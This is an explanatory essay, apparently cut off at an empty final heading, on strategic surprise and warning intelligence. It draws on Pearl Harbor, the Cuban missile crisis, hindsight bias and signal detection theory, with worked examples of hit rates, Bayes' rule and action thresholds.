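# Strategic surprise and telling warning signals from noise

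## What strategic surprise is and how warning is meant to prevent it

Strategic surprise is a government's sudden discovery that it has misjudged a grave threat or change and is unprepared for it. The best-known examples are attacks that open a war, but a revolution in an allied country or the collapse of a rival power can have the same effect. In most of these cases, officials had some evidence beforehand. Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work meant to turn such evidence into warnings that leaders can use. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) traces it to the early Cold War, when Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration and long-range weapons were adding to the fear of surprise attack. Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook for analysts.

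Eight cases supply much of the evidence about how warning works and fails:

- Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, in Operation Barbarossa, after Stalin had discounted repeated reports that it would.
- Japanese carrier aircraft struck the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941.
- Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, while Israeli military intelligence still thought war unlikely.
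- A revolution in Iran drove out the Shah, an ally of the United States, in early 1979.
- The Soviet Union lost its hold on Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in December 1991, an outcome for which few Western governments had planned.
- Al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001.
- Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, which American officials had predicted and French and German ones had doubted.
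- Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251, by the figures of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, West Point.

### What counts as strategic surprise

The political scientist Ariel Levite defines strategic surprise as an actor's sudden realisation that it has been working from a wrong picture of the threat, because it failed to predict, failed to prepare, or both. Avner Barnea quotes him in *Strategic Surprise* (2025), an exchange with the scholar Azar Gat for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). Gat limits the term to surprise at the very beginning of a war, while Barnea also applies it to events without any attack, such as the 1973 oil embargo and President Sadat's 1977 offer of peace to Israel. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*,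 an article in a Yale journal, gives a good reason for the wider use: a surprise is strategic because of its consequences for the victim, whatever the people who caused it intended. For example, the United States lost an ally when Iranians brought down the Shah, although they were not trying to surprise Washington.

Strategic surprise, which comes at the opening of a conflict, differs from surprise in the middle of a war. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, most classical authors on war treated surprise as a feature of battle. Wirtz (2024) explains in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* that surprise in battle hampers an enemy who is already fighting back, whereas strategic surprise temporarily leaves the defender unable to resist. The attacker can then do things that it could never do against an alert opponent, as when ten men with box-cutters destroyed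 the World Trade Center. A defender may therefore dismiss reports of an attack because it correctly calculates that the attack would fail against alert forces, although the attacker is counting on those forces being unprepared.

A government can be unprepared for an attack without being surprised by it. A small state may watch a stronger neighbour mass its army and correctly expect an invasion, but lack the means to stop it. A government can also fail to predict the date of an attack and still be ready for it. Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst writing for the agency's school of analysis, compares this to a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can fit good lights, strong locks and an alarm. He also cites scholars who argue that a prepared government with no notice of a particular attack limits the damage better than an unprepared government that has notice.

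The attacks of 11 September are hard to classify this way. Davis concluded from the public record that intelligence had given a general warning, and that policy officials had received and believed it but had not taken protective measures to match. They did not know the time, place or method. It helps to think of surprise as a matter of degree. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) adopts a scheme from the Israeli scholar Ephraim Kam that divides surprise into three parts: the victim expected something else, had not prepared for that time and place, and could not respond effectively once the event began. A government can suffer one of these without the others.

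### The vocabulary of warning

In roughly Davis's terms, strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, without its exact time, place or method, while tactical warning gives the time, place or method of a particular attack. Grabo instead distinguishes them by how far the attack has progressed. Strictly speaking, she writes, tactical warning belongs to the commander at the front, whose radar or sentries detect forces already moving. She admits that the distinction is not always clear, and asks which kind of warning it would have been if someone had predicted the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on the afternoon before it began. Davis's distinction is more useful because it matches what leaders can do with the information. They can use strategic warning to justify more guards, larger stocks or a new defence plan, and tactical warning to send a particular unit to a particular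 place that night.

A signal is evidence that is more likely to appear if the feared event is coming than if it is not. Suppose an army moves fuel to the border before nine in ten invasions, but also in three in ten ordinary years, for exercises. News of the fuel is then a modest signal, since it is only three times as likely before an invasion as in an ordinary year. Noise is information that competes with signals and does not help predict the event in question. The same report can therefore be noise to an analyst watching for an invasion and a signal to a colleague watching for a coup.

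An indicator is an observable development that analysts choose in advance as a sign that a threat is growing. US agencies began listing indicators in about 1948, based on the steps that the Soviet Union would or might take before a war. Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is the expected step, such as a call-up of reservists, from an *indication*, which is news that the step is under way. The absence of something can also be an indication.

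Most indicators are evidence of what an adversary is able to do (its capabilities), while leaders mostly want to know what it plans to do (its intentions). Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate capabilities and not intentions. Grabo thinks this rule is sound for a field commander, who must be ready for whatever the opposing army can do, but inadequate for a government. Somebody has to judge intentions because, as Gat argues in reply to Barnea, no country can keep its forces on high alert against everything its neighbours could do, least of all one that depends on mobilising reservists.

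Grabo also doubts that capabilities are easier to assess than intentions. She writes that China's deployments to Manchuria before its November 1950 offensive in Korea were probably at least double what most analysts estimated at the time. She treats capabilities and intentions as one problem because states do not ordinarily pay for a large, sudden buildup that they never expect to use, so the buildup is often the best evidence of intention. She concedes that this inference is weaker than it looks, because a state that has massed its army may get what it wants by negotiation and never attack. The inference is weaker still for armed groups, whose members and boundaries are hard to identify, let alone count.

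### One report's path through the warning process

In a hypothetical case, a country is secretly preparing to invade its neighbour, and a railway clerk near the border tells a foreign agent that eleven trainloads of army fuel arrived this week.

The first step is collection, and it can fail before any analyst has made a mistake. The government may have no agent in that province, or the neighbour may have disguised the freight. Collection can also suffer from what Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, calls the streetlight effect. An intelligence service asks its collectors about the threats it already knows, gets answers about those threats, and becomes more confident that it is looking in the right place.

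The next step is interpretation. The fuel could be for an invasion or for the neighbour's yearly manoeuvres, and an analyst cannot tell which from the clerk's report alone. An odd item about field hospitals from two months ago might settle the question, if anybody kept it. In Grabo's experience, the best warning analysis goes back over weeks and months of material, and the newest report often matters only because it confirms an old fragment. This work is hardest in a crisis, when the number of items that deserve attention can rise tenfold. The analyst may also have made up his mind already. Grabo knew of analysts who had ruled out an attack and then played down the evidence of a buildup or left it out of their reports.

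If this analyst does believe the invasion is coming, the next stage is transmission. His draft goes through supervisors, other agencies and editors, any of whom can delay it, soften it or restrict who may read it. By the time the minister sees it, the key sentence may be that the neighbour could attack if it chose to, which sounds like reassurance that it has not chosen to. Grabo holds that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and recognises it as a warning.

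The minister then has to decide whether to act. Calling up reservists takes workers out of the factories, may push the neighbour towards war, and will look foolish if nothing happens. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how to judge warnings, calls decision-makers' readiness to take a warning seriously "receptivity", and lists career worries, conflicting interests and a preference for the status quo as things that reduce it. A minister may also wait for proof, which nobody can provide while the other government can still change its mind.

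Even a minister who believes a warning needs time to respond. Ikani describes a critical point after which an accurate warning becomes less and less useful, because mobilisation takes longer than the days that remain. Sometimes leaders give no order. About ten days before the Chinese offensive in Korea, a US interagency committee judged that major intervention was likely. Grabo considers this a substantial warning, but she still counts the episode as a failure because nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared a defence.

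In the last step, the adversary responds. The neighbour sees the reservists arriving and can go ahead, pick another day or call off the invasion. If it calls off the invasion, the warning has succeeded but looks false. Analysts call this the warning paradox. According to some reports, for example, Hamas cancelled an attack in spring 2023 after it noticed Israeli troop movements. The minister, who has paid for a mobilisation and seen no war, may listen less carefully to the next report about fuel trains.

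Scholars disagree about how far along this path a warning must get to count as successful. Ikani counts a warning as fully successful once leaders have received it in time, accepted it and considered what to do. By that test, the American warning to President Biden about Ukraine succeeded even though Russia invaded. Grabo also requires appropriate action. Davis thinks avoiding surprise is an unrealistic standard and would judge the whole effort by the damage it prevents or limits. The choice of test matters when an inquiry assigns blame, because analysts and leaders can pass Ikani's test even if the country is still attacked.

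### Three schools of explanation

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, sorts explanations of failure into three schools, which the Combating Terrorism Center summarised in its 2024 study of the 7 October attack. Traditionalists blame psychology and leaders. Analysts see what they expect to see, talk each other into agreement or assume that the enemy reasons as they do. Even when analysts are right, their leaders may not believe them. Because these habits are human, most traditionalists expect such failures to continue. Reformists blame poor organisation, in which agencies hoard information and rigid barriers separate offices. They are more hopeful because governments can reorganise their agencies.

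Contrarians think both groups wrongly assume that collectors had obtained the decisive information. Levite, whom the Center places in this camp, argues that once people know what happened, they go back through the files and treat any report that resembles it as if it had been a signal.

Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) argues that the United States lacked intelligence specific enough to act on before both Pearl Harbor and 11 September, according to a review by the CIA historian Burkett (2017). The book challenges the conventional view that important warnings get lost amid noise or that officials lack imagination. Dahl treats leaders' willingness to accept intelligence as a separate step, but when they reject it he holds the intelligence agencies responsible, on the ground that they must have been unclear or unspecific. Burkett finds this harsh on the agencies. It also makes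 the theory difficult to refute, because any warning that leaders ignored can be described afterwards as too vague.

The schools recommend different spending. If the contrarians are right about a case, the money should have gone to agents and intercepts, because neither better training for analysts nor a merger of agencies would have helped. The test in each case is whether the government had a sufficiently precise report in time. The answer need not favour a single school. For 7 October, the Center found an accumulation of problems among both politicians and intelligence officers, with no one glaring error.

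### Situational and fundamental surprise

Writing in 1983 about the Yom Kippur War, the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished situational from fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is an unexpected event that still fits the victim's general picture of the world, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture itself was wrong. Bar gives the Yom Kippur War as an example of situational surprise, since the Egyptian and Syrian armies were the forces that Israeli intelligence watched most closely. His example of fundamental surprise is the atomic bomb. Japan's leaders knew of the science behind it but thought the weapon infeasible, and they did not expect the Americans to build and use one.

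Lanir himself classed that war as a fundamental surprise. He argued that Israelis had not only misjudged the date of the attack but also discovered that their image of their own military and social strength was false. Both readings can be correct, because the same attack can be a situational surprise for an intelligence service that knew the enemy's armies well and a fundamental one for a public that had thought itself safe.

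Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, explain Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. Analysts can list the signs of a situational surprise beforehand, and advance information can avert it. They can't do this for a fundamental surprise because they don't know what to watch for, and the information itself surprises them when it arrives. Learning from a fundamental surprise is also much harder, because people prefer the smaller explanation. Wears and Webb observed this at a large American hospital whose computers failed for 67 hours. The failure began with a broken network part, which was a situational surprise because the hospital had experienced a similar failure 13 years earlier. The fundamental surprise came when the technicians, who believed they understood their own machines, could not restart the system. Years before, an abandoned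 project had changed the permissions on its start-up files without their knowledge. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, most of them local and technical, and hardly anyone outside the computer department learned how poorly the technicians had understood the system.

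## Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, introduced the terms "signal" and "noise" to the study of warning. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962) she asked how the United States could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages and still be so unprepared on 7 December 1941. She concluded that officials had plenty of evidence of the attack, mixed with much more information about other things, and could not tell the two apart in time. She returned to the question in her 1965 essay *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, which the CIA included in its training volume *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967).

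By the autumn of 1941 Japan was fighting in China, had occupied French Indochina and was short of oil because of an American embargo. Its obvious next move was to go south and seize the oil and rubber of the Dutch East Indies. American officials expected that advance, but they did not expect Japan to begin by crippling the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii.

### The evidence in order

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The Americans intercepted the message and translated it in October. It now looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but the codebreaking historian David Kahn explains in *Why Weren't We Warned?* (1991, republished by HistoryNet) that officials in Washington took it as a sign of Japanese thoroughness or a way of shortening reports. Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in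 many ports, and between 1 August and 6 December the Americans intercepted 59 such messages about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. Nobody passed the message to the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short of the Army. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) suggests that this and other decrypts might have led them to see Hawaii as a likely target.

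The request was among the many decrypted Japanese messages known as MAGIC. Army codebreakers had solved Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine in September 1940, and by late 1941 the Army and Navy were translating 50 to 75 messages a day. Officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president and a few senior officials, then took them back and burned them, so readers could not keep earlier messages to compare with later ones. On 5 November these readers learned that Tokyo was preparing its "absolutely final proposal", and later messages set a deadline at the end of the month. They could see that the talks were close to collapse, but not what Japan would do next, because Tokyo never told its ambassadors about the attack plan.

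The Japanese navy's codes were harder to break. According to Kahn, American codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in the main one. They therefore followed the fleet by its radio call signs, but the Japanese changed these on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the Americans had not identified the new set when the attack came. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts that, in the last days before the attack, naval analysts in Hawaii told Kimmel they did not know where four Japanese aircraft carriers were. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, assumed that they were in home waters. This was reasonable, since carriers had also disappeared from radio traffic in February and July and had been near Japan both times. In December they were crossing the North Pacific in radio silence.

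On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a message, which it called a "war warning", saying that it expected a Japanese move within days. It named the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as possible targets. The Army told Short to carry out reconnaissance, but also to let Japan commit the first overt act and to avoid alarming civilians. Short took precautions against sabotage, parking his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them. He reported this to Washington, and nobody there corrected him. The Dorn Report found that Kimmel and Short counted on Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target, while Washington assumed that the war warning had put them on guard and did not look closely at what they were doing.

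In the first days of December the Navy learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were destroying their codes. Diplomats often do this when they expect to leave within days, so it was good evidence that war was near, though not of where it would start. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, writes that the Navy did not share the news with the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii. American listeners were also trying to catch a fake weather forecast, "east wind rain", that Tokyo had said it would broadcast if relations were about to break down. Kahn points out that even hearing it would only have confirmed that relations were in danger.

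On 6 December Tokyo began sending its Washington embassy a fourteen-part reply that ended the negotiations. The codebreakers had the last part the next morning, together with an order to deliver the reply at 1 p.m. That was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii, but also the middle of the night in Malaya, where Japanese troops landed that night. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, sent a final alert to the Pacific commands. Radio conditions had cut the Army's link to Hawaii, so the officer in charge of communications sent the alert there by commercial telegraph instead of recommending the scrambler telephone. It reached Short after the attack had begun.

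American forces in Hawaii detected the Japanese twice that morning before the attack. At about 6.30 a US warship sank a Japanese submarine just outside the harbour. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* noted that the Navy did not tell Short. Naval officers were still seeking confirmation when the bombs fell. They had checked seven submarine reports in the previous week, all of them false. At 7.02 two privates at an Army radar station picked up a large group of aircraft approaching the island. The lieutenant on duty, Kermit Tyler, knew that American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland and told them to disregard it. The first bombs fell at about 7.55.

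### Where the noise came from

Much of the competing information was about possible Japanese attacks elsewhere, chiefly to the south or in Siberia. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor, so the many reports about those places were signals of real attacks and were noise only to someone trying to predict a raid on Hawaii.

Earlier alerts had also dulled attention. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, spoke of crying wolf when he decided not to send Kimmel any more warnings about Japan.

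Secrecy kept evidence from people who could have used it, a danger Wohlstetter's essay describes as keeping signals "not only from the enemy but also from ourselves". Japan would have changed its codes if it had discovered that the Americans were reading its messages, so Washington restricted the decrypts to a few readers. Kimmel and Short likewise had orders to show the war warning to as few people as possible.

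The evidence was also scattered among offices and moved slowly. *Uncertain Oracle* notes that the United States had no central clearing house to assemble it, and that no person or agency ever had all the signals at once. Intercepts had to be sent to Washington, where they sat until a codebreaker and then one of the few translators was free. Congress found delays of up to 54 days between interception and translation.

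Finally, Americans underestimated what Japan could do and what it would dare to do. In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, Northridge, a CIA officer, blames this above all. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying, although foreign officers had watched Japanese forces fight capably in China. The American commanders who thought the harbour too shallow for torpedoes had not heard that the Japanese had recently fitted theirs with fins that let them run in shallow water. Japan also seemed unlikely to start a war with the United States, since it could not hope to win a long one.

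American policy reinforced these expectations. Washington was concentrating on the Atlantic and wanted to put off a Pacific war. In October, the Navy sent trans-Pacific shipping on a southern route to avoid incidents. This left the seas north-west of Hawaii without merchant ships that might have sighted the Japanese fleet.

Only the reports about other targets and the false alarms are noise in the strict sense. Secrecy, dispersal and fixed expectations are obstacles to receiving or recognising a signal, and they would have remained even if the Americans had collected far less irrelevant material. Better filtering can therefore deal with an excess of reports, but it cannot help a commander who never sees the relevant one, or an analyst who has already decided that Japan would not dare to attack.

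### Why the clues look clear afterwards

Wohlstetter compares people who study a past attack to "the detective-story reader who turns to the last page first". They know which clues mattered, and they soon forget how many others there were. On 5 December, an American professor with no access to secrets told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would almost certainly raid Hawaii as a diversion. Northridge tells the story to show what an open-minded person could work out from newspapers. The prediction is weak evidence that the attack was predictable, because people have forgotten the speakers who named a different weekend or island.

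The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them all how likely each of four outcomes had been, based on the facts described. He didn't tell some of them how the war had ended. He told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, giving a different outcome to each group.

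| Outcome | Average probability given by people who did not know the ending | Average probability given by people told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened. They all read the same account of the war, so the difference came only from the outcome they were told. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, much as an investigator finds signals in an old file. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated figures. This hindsight bias affects every inquiry into a surprise attack. An investigator who concludes that officials should have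 thought an attack probable may be relying on an estimate that only someone who knew the outcome would have made.

### The comparison with Cuba

Wohlstetter's second case, which ended better, was the Cuban missile crisis. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American analysts misjudged its intentions much as their predecessors had misjudged Japan's. In September the US intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow was unlikely to put such weapons on the island, because it had never placed them in an allied country and doing so was bound to provoke a sharp American reaction. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later conceded in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an article for the CIA, that it was wrong.

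The estimate also affected how analysts read new evidence. They noticed that Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, as a ship does when its cargo is bulky but light. The ships had been built to carry timber, and the analysts apparently concluded that Moscow had sent them because it could spare them. A cargo of missiles would have explained the evidence at least as well. Refugees had been reporting missiles for a year and a half, but every report that analysts could check had turned out to describe an anti-aircraft missile or no missile at all.

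General Joseph Carroll, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had thousands of such reports. From three or four of them and the odd position of an anti-aircraft site, he suspected that the Soviet Union might be building a missile base near San Cristóbal in western Cuba. Similar suspicions about other places had proved false, so he asked for a photograph instead of announcing a discovery. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane flew over the area and photographed medium-range missiles. The missiles were fully operational by 28 October, but the photographs had given President Kennedy time to choose a naval blockade, a limited step that he could justify more easily on incomplete knowledge than an air strike or an invasion.

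The United States nearly failed to discover the missiles in Cuba in time. No flight had covered San Cristóbal for 39 days, partly because of cloud and partly, it seems, because officials feared losing a plane. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that the episode was an equally stunning failure of warning, which later accounts played down because the crisis ended well. The intelligence estimate certainly failed. But a weak signal can be enough if it shows someone where to look, the target is still there when they look, and time remains to respond. The missiles stood in fields for weeks, whereas the Japanese fleet was moving through an empty ocean, and Kimmel did not order an all-round air search for it.

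### Were the signals buried or absent?

The most direct challenge to Wohlstetter came from the contrarian school. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, Levite (1987) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, before which American codebreakers had uncovered the Japanese plan. He contends that before 7 December the United States had collected nothing that pointed to Pearl Harbor itself, which would mean that the failure was one of collection.

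Kahn reaches the same conclusion from the history of the codes. Japan never radioed the strike force a message that mentioned Pearl Harbor, and it told none of its diplomats about the plan, so even the most skilled codebreakers could not have found the target in diplomatic messages. He calls Wohlstetter's thesis wrong and writes that "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack."

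*Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), an official history written for the National Security Agency, examines Japanese naval messages that the Americans intercepted in 1941 but did not translate until 1945. Parker believes they showed Japan assembling a large carrier force for a distant target in the Pacific, and that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to naval rather than diplomatic messages. Kahn replies that this too is hindsight, since the messages never mention Pearl Harbor. But if Parker is even partly right, the failure was in reading the messages, not in collecting them or picking them out from the noise.

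The political scientist Richard Betts reviewed Levite's book critically in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). He had argued earlier, in *Surprise Attack*, that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve their warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give any. On this view, Pearl Harbor is a poor case to generalise from. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion, and better intelligence collection would not obviously have changed his mind. The comparison with Midway is also uneven, because the United States and Japan were already at war by then, and American admirals needed to be persuaded only of where Japan would attack.

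Betts's position has some support in what the commanders already knew. American war games had opened with a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor, and in January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan planned a surprise attack there. The Army board that investigated the disaster in 1944 pointed out in *Critical Period* that a joint plan for Hawaii's defence had ranked air attack as the primary threat. Yet Kimmel told the board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. The two statements are compatible, since a plan lists what an enemy could do and Kimmel meant what he thought Japan was about to do. They also show that the commanders had imagined the raid and set the thought aside.

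One way to decide between the two sides is to ask whether each item would have appeared if Japan had been planning only to move south. The broken talks, the burned codes and the final message would have, so they were strong signals of war but hardly any evidence about Hawaii. The missing carriers would probably have gone quiet too, to cover the southern landings. The request for ship positions is harder to judge. Kahn's count shows that Japan was watching many ports, but the answer depends on whether Tokyo also asked for Manila or San Diego to be divided into areas. If it asked this only about Pearl Harbor, Levite's claim is too strong. The submarine and the radar contact were strong evidence of an attack on Hawaii, since neither would have appeared in a purely southern campaign, but they gave the defenders little more than an hour's warning.

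Levite and Kahn therefore have the better case about where the attack would come, up until the final morning. But it does not show that better collection would have saved the fleet. The American forces in the Philippines had a machine for reading Japan's diplomatic cipher, and General Douglas MacArthur had at least nine hours between hearing of Pearl Harbor and the first attack on his own forces. Japanese pilots still found his planes lined up wing-tip to wing-tip. This supports Dahl's view that success takes both precise intelligence and commanders willing to act on it.

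How much warning the commanders in Hawaii needed depends on what they were supposed to do with it. To intercept the Japanese fleet at sea, they would have needed to know the target and roughly the date, and nobody in Washington or Hawaii knew both. To disperse aircraft, man the guns and have radar centre staff take unidentified planes seriously, they only needed to believe that war might begin that week and that Hawaii was within Japan's reach. The war warning of 27 November was reason enough to believe the first, and their own defence plan was reason enough to believe the second.

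## How much evidence should trigger a warning

A commander can post extra guards on weak evidence because little is lost if no attack comes. Mobilising the reserves requires stronger evidence because a false alarm would do far more harm. Signal detection theory makes this trade-off precise. The theory grew out of the military problem of detecting aircraft by radar, and McClelland (2011) proposes in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* that intelligence agencies use it to measure how well they warn.

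### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that an intelligence service monitors the radio traffic of a hostile neighbour's army and raises an alert in any week when the traffic passes a set level. The neighbour attacks, on average, in one week out of 1,000, or about once in 19 years. This is the base rate. The service raises an alert in 90 per cent of the weeks that bring an attack (its hit rate) and in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks (its false-alarm rate). Over 100,000 weeks, which could mean 100 such borders watched for 19 years each, the results would be:

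| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 4,995 false alarms |
| No alert | 10 misses | 94,905 correct rejections |

The service makes mistakes because an army usually talks more before both attacks and exercises, so the same level of traffic can precede either. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates a similar overlap with eye pressure, which doctors measure to detect glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A diseased eye is about twice as likely as a healthy one to give a reading of 30, and about half as likely to give a reading of 20.

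Each of these comparisons is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the feared condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. An alert in the radio example has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.

Someone has to choose the warning threshold, which is the level of traffic that sets off an alert. Signal detection theorists call it the decision criterion. Lowering it catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

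### Seeing better and warning more readily

A service can raise its hit rate by getting better at telling dangerous weeks from ordinary ones, or simply by raising more alerts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures only the first of these. It is the distance between the average evidence in attack weeks and the average evidence in ordinary weeks, counted in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of week, then:

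d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For the radio service, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. A service that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. With the same radio receivers, the service could choose a stricter threshold, with 73 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms, or a more lenient one, with 98 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms. Both points lie on one curve because d′ is the same. A better source, such as an agent on the neighbour's general staff, might give 90 per cent hits with only 1 per cent false alarms. That point lies on a higher curve, which the service could not reach with the radio receivers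 at any threshold.

The two kinds of improvement are easy to confuse. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old ones. The other recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but mistakes 50 per cent of the new ones for old ones. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes more readily.

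Governments may also require less evidence of a threat after a disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the plane without judging it hostile. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the first incident probably made American commanders in the Persian Gulf readier to fire. He suspects a similar shift between the missed attacks of 11 September and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Experiments show that people change how much evidence they require when the consequences of misses and false alarms change, but pairs of incidents like these are weak evidence that commanders or analysts did so. Anyone who credits a reformed agency with catching more threats should check whether its false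 alarms have also risen.

### What an alert is worth

An alert from a service with a 90 per cent hit rate does not mean a 90 per cent chance of attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right figure. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack in any given week are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 999, a probability of 18 ÷ 1,017, or about 1.8 per cent. The table gives the same answer, since 90 of the 5,085 alerts precede an attack. The alert makes an attack almost 18 times as likely, but ordinary weeks are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. In a week without an alert, the probability of attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

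Whether 1.8 per cent is enough to act on depends on the response. Let C be the cost of responding when no attack comes, and B the net loss that a response averts when one does. If the probability of attack is p, a response averts B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average, it is worthwhile when:

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + B)

If B is 100 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. The government should therefore respond to the alert, even though about 98 per cent of such alerts are false. Over the 100,000 weeks, it would prevent losses worth 9,000 times C and spend 4,995 times C on needless responses.

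According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced thresholds for action to medicine in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives two examples: doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Each response to a threat has its own threshold, so the same alert can justify cancelling soldiers' leave without justifying a general mobilisation. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds at once when a decision-maker can choose among graded actions.

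Responding to every alert is better than ignoring them all, but the radio service could still choose a better threshold. The likelihood ratio of 18 is an average over all alerts, from traffic just above the set level to traffic far above it. Traffic just above the level has a ratio of only about 1.7, which is below the minimum of 10 needed to justify a response when the odds are 1 to 999 and B is 100 times C. The next table compares four thresholds on the service's ROC curve.

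| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Chance of attack after an alert | Net benefit over 100,000 weeks, in multiples of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44% | 30% | 4,250 |
| 1% | 73% | 6.8% | 6,260 |
| 5% | 90% | 1.8% | 4,005 |
| 20% | 98% | 0.5% | −10,200 |

The best threshold for the radio service gives about 75 per cent hits and 1.2 per cent false alarms. That threshold would look terrible to an inquiry into any one of the 25 attacks in 100 that it misses. The agent on the general staff, with 90 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms, would bring the net benefit to about 8,000, more than the radio service could achieve at any threshold.

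### Zeira's two parrots

Eli Zeira headed Israeli military intelligence when Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) repeats a comparison that Zeira later used to explain why warning is difficult. Each day, a red parrot predicts war and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of days of peace, only the blue parrot has ever been right. Zeira asked which parrot one would believe.

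In the worked example, the blue parrot would be right in 99.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 95 per cent for the radio service, but it would miss all 100 attacks. The red parrot would miss none, but a government that mobilised every week on its advice would lose 89,900 times C over the whole period. Each parrot's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate (0 per cent for the blue one and 100 per cent for the red one), so its predictions have no value as evidence. An analyst who always predicts peace can likewise have an excellent record without being able to tell when a war is about to start.

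For this reason, McClelland advises agencies to record hits and false alarms separately instead of judging themselves by the percentage of predictions that come true. This requires forecasts definite enough to score, and a forecast that something "could" happen can't be scored because it is never wrong. When he searched recent unclassified US intelligence estimates, he found many uses of "could" and other vague words, but few of the agencies' own standard probability words.

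### Adding a second report

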